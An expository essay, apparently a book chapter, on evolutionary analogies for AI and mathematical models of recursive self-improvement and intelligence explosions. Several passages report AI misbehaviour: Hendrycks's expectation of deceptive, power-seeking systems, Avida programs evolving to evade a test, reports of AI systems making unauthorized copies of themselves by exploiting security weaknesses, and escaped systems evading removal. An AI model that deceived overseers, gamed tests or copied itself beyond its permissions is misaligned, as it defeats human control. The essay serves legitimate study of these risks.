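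At 10% a month, the older copies would multiply about 36 billion-fold in 255 months, and the world would run out of computers long before then. But a shortage that slowed all copies in the same proportion would leave the ratio of variant to older copies rising just as fast. Poor inheritance would be a greater obstacle to the variant. If 2% of its copies lost their advantage each month, the number with the advantage would grow by 9.8% a month instead of 12% (1.12 × 0.98 = 1.098). That is slower than the older copies' 10%, so the variant would never take over. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so even a small advantage can accumulate.

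The same calculation applies to a program that spreads because customers like it and to one that copies itself onto other people's machines. Much of the argument about AI is over how much the difference between these two programs matters.

### Hanson and Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that machines would probably surpass the cleverest human within centuries, by as much as that human surpasses a mouse. Hanson replied in *Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict* that humanity has been accumulating useful innovations all along, first in its genes and later in its culture and surroundings. He thought civilization already surpasses the people of 100,000 years ago by a similar margin on many mental tasks.

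Hanson also thought the dangers were familiar. Chalmers feared that superintelligent machines would compete with people for resources and act on different values, but older generations have always had both problems with younger ones. Today people handle the competition for resources by saving for retirement. For the difference in values, Hanson suggested contracts in which an older generation pays a younger one to keep certain loyalties, though he admitted that courts enforce few such terms.

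Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, objected that Hanson had ignored time. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade. At that rate they would rise 90 points in 300 years, which is far less than the gap between a human and a mouse. Hanson's forecast depends on growth speeding up again, and his evidence for that is a handful of past growth modes. Chalmers also doubted that contracts would work, because people might have too little to offer a much more powerful machine, and it might have little reason to respect their courts.

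Hanson, in *When Is “Soon”?*, answered that people have always been much weaker than their distant descendants. They coped because each generation dealt mainly with the next, which was about as powerful as itself. If everything sped up by the same amount, the same events would happen in less time, and the same ways of coping could work. "Soon" therefore means little without knowing what else happens over the same period.

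This is a good point about machines dealing with other machines, but human lives won't speed up with them. If a new generation of AI arrived every month, a person who lived to 80 would overlap with 960 generations. Hanson imagined a similar case, in which a society preserved a few brains from each generation and revived them over the next thousand generations, and he doubted that this would make the society's conflicts unmanageable. He may be right about that society, but in the case that worried Chalmers, the entire human population would be living among its distant successors.

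In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Hanson argued that worries about our descendants depend little on how artificial those descendants are. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, also saw continuity but found it much more alarming than Hanson did. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions, because there are many of them, they differ in how well they do, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Competition pushes companies and governments to hand more decisions to whichever systems get results, and Hendrycks expected those systems to be deceptive and power-seeking. Evolution usually produces selfish animals, except under conditions that favour behaviour such as helping relatives or trading favours, and he thought AI was unlikely to meet those conditions.

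### Wolves and spaniels

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, since they vary, inherit their temperament, and are bred selectively. For many breeds, people killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, which produced meek, obedient dogs. Where breeders wanted fighting dogs, selection produced those instead.

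Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, current AI is domesticated, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich point out that a domesticated system can still be dangerous, since an army could select AI systems for lethality.

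They also argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. AI development differs in several ways from evolution in the wild.

| | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, undirected changes | Mostly deliberate changes, some very large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
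| Copying errors | Rare, but a source of new variants | Almost none |
| Selection | By survival and breeding | By developers, customers and regulators |

Complex cells make at most about one lasting error per ten billion letters of DNA each generation, and evolution depends on those errors. A computer can compare a copied file with the original and correct any difference, so random mutation nearly disappears. Variation continues because developers keep retraining and altering their models, but they make most of those changes for a reason and can foresee some of the effects.

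Vinge's contrast between natural selection and thought is a strong argument that the process changes when minds take over from genes. But human inventors have always used foresight, and Arthur's account of technology includes them. If AI systems take over the design work, they may have much better foresight, but designing with foresight won't be new. Boudry and Friederich expect self-improving machines to plan their own development too, and see no reason why superintelligent ones would leave it to blind trial and error. They suggest that the age of blind selection is ending. People and their livestock already make up more than 96% of mammals by weight, and humans control much of the livestock's breeding.

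A competitive market can still produce results that nobody in it wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer, because passengers and regulators punished dangerous airlines. They acknowledge that AI has so many uses that regulators will struggle to identify every danger in advance, and that engineers understand neural networks much less well than aircraft. They compare AI developers to early plant breeders, who knew nothing about DNA and occasionally produced poisonous potatoes. They don't discuss another weakness in the airline comparison, which is that an AI system's faults may stay hidden while it gains customers, whereas everyone notices a plane crash and investigators can usually find the cause.

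### Parasites in a computer

In April 2026, the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, the biologist who helped draw up the list of major transitions, published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*. They discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people choose the goals and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems reproduce in an open environment and whatever spreads best becomes common, whether or not anyone wants it.

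Their main evidence about ecosystems comes from decades of experiments with simple programs. The biologist Thomas Ray created one of the best known, Tierra, around 1990. He filled a computer's memory with copies of an 80-instruction program that did nothing but copy itself. The programs competed for memory and processing time, and Ray set the computer to introduce random errors. Parasites soon appeared. One was only 45 instructions long because it had lost its copying instructions and used those of its neighbours. Resistant hosts evolved next, then programs that exploited the parasites, and later cheats that exploited cooperating programs.

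Human selection can go wrong in such systems as well. In Avida, a later program of the same kind, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop evolution from speeding up reproduction. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received the test's fixed inputs. When he varied the inputs, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some passed by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking reproduction in the main population.

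Ofria's programs evolved something that worked like deception, although they understood nothing. This bears on Boudry and Friederich's objection that stories about AI systems hiding their motives from developers presuppose the selfishness they are meant to explain. In Avida, hiding evolved without any motive, because it let programs survive the test. But those programs also reproduced on their own, which commercial AI models don't normally do.

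Tierra has a similar limitation as evidence. It shows what selection does once programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, but Ray built those conditions in, so it doesn't show how likely AI systems are to reach them.

Müller and colleagues think AI research is moving in that direction. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to write a modified version, tests it and may keep it as a parent for others. The agents also get better at modifying agents. Müller and colleagues think such systems could begin a new major transition if they came to reproduce in the open, because both the unit of evolution and its material would have changed. They call this possibility "Life 2.0".

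They expect this evolution to be fast. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, evolvable AI could pass on improvements it acquired during use and redesign itself without waiting for lucky mutations. Boudry and Friederich treat this directedness as a reason to call AI development less Darwinian. The two views are compatible, because foresight can make evolution both faster and less blind. Whether that is good for people depends on whose goals the foresight serves.

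### How close is the wild?

Boudry answered in May 2026, first in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He agreed that blind selection would be dangerous but disagreed that it was near. He points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents were selected to reproduce based on their scores on coding tests that people had chosen. None of them reproduced outside the experiment.

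Müller and colleagues objected that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which have little effect on how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what lets people control animals. Boudry replied that chess programs have long been far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. That shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire for power, but a chess program can only choose moves. An AI agent that can write code and rent computers has some means of affecting its own reproduction, whether or not it wants to.

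They also disagreed about models that anyone can download, which thousands of people can copy and change for their own purposes. Müller and colleagues consider this closer to ecology than to farming. Boudry compares it to the history of dogs, which many owners bred in different directions without a central plan. He concedes that some users will breed AI for fraud or addiction, but argues that the harm will then come from human goals, as it does with cigarettes. He may be right about where the goals come from, but nobody has to intend the overall result. If people keep whichever chatbot holds their attention longest, chatbots could become more addictive even if every user would prefer otherwise.

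The argument continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July. Müller and colleagues, in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), argue that developers can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and that this can miss rare disasters. The arithmetic supports this point. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, but at a million uses a day it would occur about once a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that animal breeders also judged by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years. That is true, but breeding failures could do only local damage.

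Boudry also argues that language models don't deceive in the biological sense. A moth whose false eyes fool a bird leaves more offspring, but a deployed model gains no offspring by fooling its user. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who observes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training methods, and that whole systems don't face pressure to survive. This is a useful correction to talk of AI fighting to survive, but it is less reassuring about training. If misleading answers score well, training can make them more common without giving the model any drive to survive.

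Müller and colleagues' most concrete evidence is that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and have exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorized copies on other computers. They don't present this as a product of evolution, and selection needs more than copying. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, but most barely evolve because they don't produce new variants. Escaped AI copies would have to differ in ways that affected their spread, pass those differences on, and keep finding computers powerful enough to run them. Unlike most viruses, though, a capable AI system could create variation by rewriting its own copies.

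Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it is measurable. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve. This makes sense because the same model could be harmless in a chat window but able to reproduce with tools and a budget.

If some systems did escape, attempts to remove them would favour the ones hardest to find, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race like the one between viruses and antivirus software, with tame AI used to hunt wild AI. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. They sometimes do, however, especially when the hosts have had no previous exposure to them. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a fungal disease spread partly by human trade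 had contributed to the presumed extinction of 90 amphibian species. Boudry nonetheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, as do his opponents.

### Humans and AI as one individual

A new major transition could also join people and AI. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a scenario in which each person has an AI device that affects how well they survive and reproduce. When two people have a child, the child inherits their genes, and the child's device receives algorithms from the parents' devices. Successful combinations of human and AI would then pass to the next generation, and selection could act on the combination.

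Mitochondria are a precedent for this kind of union. Rainey's version doesn't require changing the human genome, because a custom of copying software from parents to children would supply the inheritance.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) considers three routes. In the first, powerful AI systems might never reproduce but still change how human evolution works, by organising the society in which people live and have children. In the second, AI lineages that do reproduce might form partnerships with people. In the third, AI might become part of each child's upbringing and pass from one generation to the next, as language does. Rainey puts today's large language models on the first route. They persist through retraining and keep what they have learned, which resembles the inheritance of acquired traits, but they don't have offspring.

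He also gives the example of some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, which spread from one animal to another. Each began as cells in a single animal's body and became a separate lineage that evolves on its own and lives as a parasite on its hosts. Something humanity makes could likewise break away and become humanity's partner or parasite.

The partnership would evolve slowly, because people reproduce slowly. If a combination of human and AI had the 1.8% advantage from the earlier example in each human generation, it would need 255 generations to grow from 1% to half of the population. At 25 years per generation, that is about 6,400 years, and the AI would have changed beyond recognition long before then. A useful combination could spread much faster if families copied the software of successful neighbours, but then the person and the software would no longer share the line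 of descent that would make them a single evolutionary individual. It is hard to see how the pair could keep that shared descent and still spread quickly.

### Selection without progress

Selection might continue even if progress, or anything people value, does not. In Tierra the parasites succeeded by becoming simpler, and one later program that could copy itself without help was only 22 instructions long. Becoming simpler let programs make more copies per unit of computer time, but it was a loss by most other measures.

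Nick Bostrom set out the human version of this problem in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined digital minds that can copy themselves. Some spend part of their income on art, friendship, games and other things that make life worthwhile, while others spend everything on making more copies. Suppose the first group grows by 10% a month and the second by 12%. Even if neither group attacks the other, the second will grow from 1% of the population to 99% in 510 months.

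Bostrom anticipated the objection that art and jokes must be useful because people evolved to enjoy them. He suggested that many of them act as displays, like a peacock's tail, which prove a person's qualities because they are hard to fake. Digital minds might be able to check one another's abilities using fewer resources, which would make the displays wasteful. He also described minds that gradually hand over their functions to specialised modules that perform them better. The result might be an enormously complex economy in which nobody is conscious.

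His argument should worry anyone who finds the continuity model comforting, because a future that obeys all the old evolutionary laws could be as alien as one beyond a singularity. The argument also weakens Hanson's reassurance about generations, since passing on wealth and power peacefully wouldn't ensure that the heirs shared any of their ancestors' values.

This outcome is not inevitable, though. In the example, the number of minds that enjoy art still grows by 10% a month, even as their share of the population shrinks. Their numbers would fall only if the other minds took their resources or drove up the price of computers until they couldn't afford to exist. Secure property could protect them for a long time. For the worst cases, Bostrom proposed a worldwide policy to change which ways of life have an advantage, and he thought this might require a single global authority.

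Foresight might also help. A mind that values art could put all its income into growth now and plan to make art later, once expansion is no longer possible. Meanwhile, it would compete on equal terms with a mind that cares only about copying, so selection wouldn't favor either. The plan would work only if the mind still wanted to make art after many rounds of copying and redesign.

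## When does self-improvement run away?

Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI helps design better AI, whether it does a little of the work or all of it. Each improvement provides a better designer for the next round, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. The loop speeds up if the designers improve faster than the problems get harder. Otherwise it slows down, so a machine that can design a better machine won't necessarily start an explosion.

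*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so the same computers can then run two such researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write the next 18. Progress fizzles out because each doubling takes longer than the last.

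Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, each three quarters as long as the one before. Together, the infinitely many doublings take only 8 months.

### Three kinds of growth

The general rule is Sandberg's formula again, with A for capability, A′ for the speed at which it improves and k for the constant:

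A′ = kA^φ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, kA^(φ − 1). When A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(φ − 1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling always takes one year.

| φ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 75 | never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 13.9 | never |
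| 1 | 1 | 10 | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | just under 2 | 2 |

The growth rate falls over time when φ is below 1, though capability still rises without limit, and growth stays exponential when φ is exactly 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) recalled his surprise that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. He then found that any exponent above 1 produces one, and that an exponent closer to 1 only delays it. In this table, an exponent of 1.01 would put the singularity about 145 years away.

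*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if capability A starts at 1 and always grows at a rate of at least kA^φ, with φ above 1, it becomes infinite no later than time 1/(k(φ − 1)).

The futures on either side of the threshold at φ = 1 are completely different, but only in the long run. A thousandfold gain takes 13.9 years just below the threshold and 7.5 years just above it. Many people would find either pace alarming, and for most of that time they would struggle to tell which one they were seeing.

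### The research equation

The exponent φ combines several effects. Economists separate them with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

A′ = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive it is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that a given number of researchers can sustain falls by a factor of 2^β.

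With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential population growth.

AI could supply the labour instead. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. AI labour is then C × A, and substituting this for L gives:

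A′ = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the simple formula again, with φ = 1 + λ − β. The growing AI workforce adds λ to the exponent, and the growing difficulty of ideas subtracts β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1:

r = λ/β

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 1.2 by the definition used here and 1.1 by Ord's. The two numbers always fall on the same side of 1.

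The ratio r = λ/β is useful because researchers can estimate it before AI takes over their work. It is roughly the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles. In Forethought's two examples, r is about 0.63 for the fizzle and 1.71 for the explosion. For real AI research, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which allows either outcome.

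Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion of labour, because A measures how cheaply AI can do research, not how intelligent it is. Developers could also make their systems more intelligent, and would presumably choose whichever mix of the two worked best, so he treats the equation as something of a lower bound.

The equation may still overstate how much a huge workforce can do at once. It implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, however small λ is. The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

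Trammell adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen in parallel. The limit rises as people or AI systems find better ways to divide the work and combine the results. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, r above 1 still leads to an explosion. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. So in his model, r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. Nobody has good measurements of how fast the limit rises.

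### Solomonoff's infinity

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published an early model of this kind. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

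After any number of doublings, the time left equals the time the last doubling took. After 3.5 years, computers are only eight times as fast as at the start. The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, and the twentieth would have to take two minutes, including the time to design, manufacture and install the new chips.

The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was less abrupt. The cost of computing halved every four years while humans did the research, and every two years once machines had doubled the size of the research community. His main example assumes that people spend $10 million a year on the machines, at a time when $100 million buys as much research ability as all human computer scientists have. The model then reaches infinity after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens the wait to 4.6 years and spending a tenth as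 much lengthens it to 21.5, so a hundredfold difference in spending changes the wait less than fivefold.

Solomonoff didn't expect infinity either. He thought it meant the equations would stop working, probably because they relied on the cost of computing falling exponentially forever. But he considered a hundredfold increase in research capacity very likely within those 11 years. He compared the result to relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

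In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), humans add to the world's knowledge at a steady pace, and computers add more in proportion to their total power. Moravec first assumed that computing power grew exponentially with knowledge, then decided this was too optimistic and tried weaker assumptions. In one version, the power of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge, so total power is proportional to knowledge squared, which is enough for a singularity. If only one of them grew with knowledge, total power would be proportional to knowledge and growth would only be exponential.

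### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In all these power-law formulas, growth is either exponential or slower, or else it reaches infinity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formulas. He replaces kA^φ with any function f(A), so that A′ = f(A). At speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time to climb from A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

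Capability reaches infinity on a definite date if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, and if f(A) stays above zero, so that progress never stalls.

If f(A) = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes roughly half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no limit, so capability never becomes infinite. But it does overtake every exponential, because it grows as a double exponential, meaning the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

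If f(A) = A(log A)² instead, the doublings take roughly 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year, and so on. Together they take about 1.6 years, so there is again a singularity.

Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their number, because they benefit a little from one another's work. Kurzweil preferred the same form, partly because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord grants that only a narrow range of conditions would produce it, and that a slight increase in the difficulty of research could bring growth back below it.

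The difference would also be hard to notice. On the A log A curve, 100 doublings take a little over five years and multiply capability by about 10³⁰. A thousand doublings take seven and a half years. Real-world limits would have to stop this growth almost as soon as they would stop growth towards infinity.

Accelerating growth doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would never become infinite, but economists using the power-law formula would conclude that it was heading for infinity. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level of capability up to infinity, so without further assumptions, no finite record can show whether it is met. Jafari and colleagues propose testing for runaway growth by estimating φ from data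 on AI development. Ord accepts such estimates only as limited evidence.

### The length of a round

The equations so far also treat improvement as continuous, with each gain contributing to the next immediately. Real feedback has a delay. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. In AI development, each step can take months, because somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time taken by one loop the generation time.

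Suppose the generation time is fixed and each round adds A² to capability, A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about 11 trillion after six rounds. From the same start, the continuous equation A′ = A² reaches infinity in the time of a single round. With separate rounds, capability is finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds have happened by then and each has added a finite amount. This remains true if the added amount grows faster than A², or if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even a second.

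Roodman's growing economy stayed finite for the same reason. Ord turns the observation into an exact theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. There is a singularity if and only if both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could complete infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. Capability stays below some ceiling, even after infinitely many rounds, if the boundlessness condition fails. When both hold, capability passes every finite level before some fixed date.

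One of Ord's examples shows that the theorem has little to do with speed in the ordinary sense. The rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … of a year, and each multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is the capability at the start of the round. Starting from 1, capability becomes a number with 620 digits in just over two years. But the total time of the rounds grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

In the other example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. The infinitely many rounds take about 100.6 years in total, at which point capability becomes infinite. After 100 years, though, it has risen by only about 516. Over the first century, the process without a singularity therefore grows far more than the one with it.

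The theorem is about generation time, which is easy to confuse with doubling time. If every round takes six months but the gain per round keeps growing, the doubling time shrinks towards zero and growth is faster than any exponential, but there is still no singularity.

### Can rounds keep getting shorter?

Solomonoff's doublings meet the condition in Ord's theorem because each new generation of computers arrives in half the time the last one took. Forethought describes how AI training could speed up too. If new algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, developers can make the next training run a third as long and still use the remaining tenfold gain for a more powerful system. Forethought argues that training times could eventually approach zero as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last.

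For a singularity, the runs must keep shrinking indefinitely, and fast enough that their total length is finite. Runs of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a month and so on approach zero too slowly, so their total length has no limit.

Ord considers this very unlikely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and improving the main stage of AI training takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, in seconds. But such quick loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better. An AI that kept redesigning its scaffolding without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements.

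Several loops can run at once, and a faster one can take over some of the work of a slower one. For example, a simulation might replace a month of physical tests. The shortest useful round could therefore be much shorter than today's but still well above zero. Ord's theorem does not estimate this minimum, although a minimum of one day would produce a very different future from one of a year.

### From human speed to machine speed

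Ord expects an explosion to have four phases if each round of self-improvement multiplies capability by a constant factor and rounds can't get shorter than some minimum.

| Phase | Length of a round | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the research | Long and steady | Exponential |
| AI takes over more and more of it | Falling | Faster than exponential |
| AI does all of it at top speed | Short and steady | Exponential, but much faster |
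| Capability nears a ceiling | Short and steady | Levelling off |

Suppose each round of self-improvement doubles capability and takes human researchers 12 months. AI then makes every round 10% shorter than the one before, until rounds reach a minimum of one month. After a little over eight years, capability is about 8 million times its starting level and doubles every month from then on. At nine years it is about 4 billion times the starting level, whereas without the one-month minimum it would have become infinite.

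A continuous model could predict the first eight years of this history very well and be completely wrong about the ninth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and finds that it reaches a singularity within six years. The same caution applies to that six-year estimate.

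The second phase requires rounds to get shorter, and the third requires each round to keep multiplying capability by the same factor. If each round only added a fixed amount, capability would grow linearly in the third phase. Ord finds the exponential version plausible but doesn't derive it from evidence about AI research.

### Where progress would level off

Ord lists several possible ceilings on self-improvement, and the highest is the limit of what intelligence can achieve. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could lose a game stacked against it. It might also be unable to predict chaotic systems.

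Limited resources could stop self-improvement at a lower level. A mind that used the whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one confined to the solar system, which has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, but reaching that level would take a very long time. Long before then, AI might reach the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, even if better kinds of hardware and software were possible. Training data could also lack knowledge that people never put into words, and the first self-improving systems may have weaknesses that they can't overcome.

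Ord's list suggests that an intelligence explosion could end far below the near-perfect rationality that discussions of superintelligence often assume. It also suggests that two explosions with different starting points could end at different levels.

A ceiling can slow progress well before AI reaches it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating when r drops below 1, which happens after a sixth of the possible doublings if r starts at 1.2 and after two thirds if it starts at 3. They acknowledge that r might follow a different path, since nobody has seen software approach such a limit.

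Jafari and colleagues derive ceilings from physical quantities such as electricity supply, cooling and the speed at which computers move data. They show that such limits alone can rule out infinite growth. But a finite power supply would also have ruled out infinite growth in 1950, and computers have improved enormously since then. The important quantity is how much room remains below the ceiling, and a proof that growth is finite doesn't provide it.

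### Fast enough to matter

Ord's results make a mathematical singularity in AI very unlikely, but they don't rule out very rapid progress. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve of progress, each year would bring a decade of progress. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability, unless their own work sped up as well.

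The path from a slow exponential to a fast one looks more like the start of a Hanson growth mode than like the hyperbolas of von Foerster and Roodman. Ord derives this path from a minimum generation time and a constant gain per round rather than from past transitions, but his argument doesn't determine how fast the new exponential would grow.

Whether self-improvement runs away depends largely on how short a round of AI research can become, and outsiders have little information about how long one takes now. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report this "generation time", especially for the two main stages of training. In the long first stage, a model learns from large amounts of data. In the later stage, it practises tasks whose answers a computer can check.

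## What could hold back AI that does AI research?

The equations for self-improvement need a value for r, the returns to research effort, and they leave out most other obstacles to research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on both r and these obstacles in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The team includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies trying to automate AI research.

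They name four frictions: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take a fixed time. They conclude that better software alone, running on a fixed stock of chips, could plausibly cause an intelligence explosion. But the evidence is thin, and they had no direct evidence on the last two frictions.

### Diminishing returns

As the easy ideas run out, progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares growth in research effort with growth in software efficiency in three subfields of AI. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting papers, and efficiency by how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance fell.

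The central estimates of r ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate was 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). For reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, the interval was 0.38 to 2.71.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of software progress for each subfield, so they had to assume steady progress. Paper counts also miss borrowed ideas, such as a technique from computer vision that language models now depend on. If research in neighbouring fields grew more slowly, including it would raise r. But companies were rapidly adding chips while software improved, and some of the gains may have depended on those chips, which would make the true r lower.

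Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using figures from OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT. Each year its computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models in general grew threefold. If computing power gets two thirds of the weight, these rates imply an r of about 0.96, roughly half the estimate from paper counts. So the choice of method affects the estimate as much as the statistical uncertainty does.

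Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the levels in the paper-count estimates and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. They average the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 for the benefit of extra researchers and β = 1.01 for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The growth rate of software quality, A, is then proportional to A^0.39.

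Each doubling of A therefore raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings. The first takes 4.5 months, which is an estimate of the current pace, and nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 17-month estimate for a tenfold speed-up depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Ho and Whitfill themselves call this unrealistic. With the same r, the speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and 44 months if λ were 0.5. The formula also reaches infinity after about 19 months, so the 17-month figure falls where the formula is least reliable.

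The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed about as much computing power as current systems. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. A workforce so much larger might speed up research immediately, before any feedback, unless another resource ran short.

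### Limited compute and data

Researchers test ideas by training experimental models, which takes computing power, or compute. Ho and Whitfill point out that if compute accounts for two thirds of research input and stays fixed while AI labour multiplies, r falls to a third of its original value. Their estimates would drop from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, so progress would no longer accelerate.

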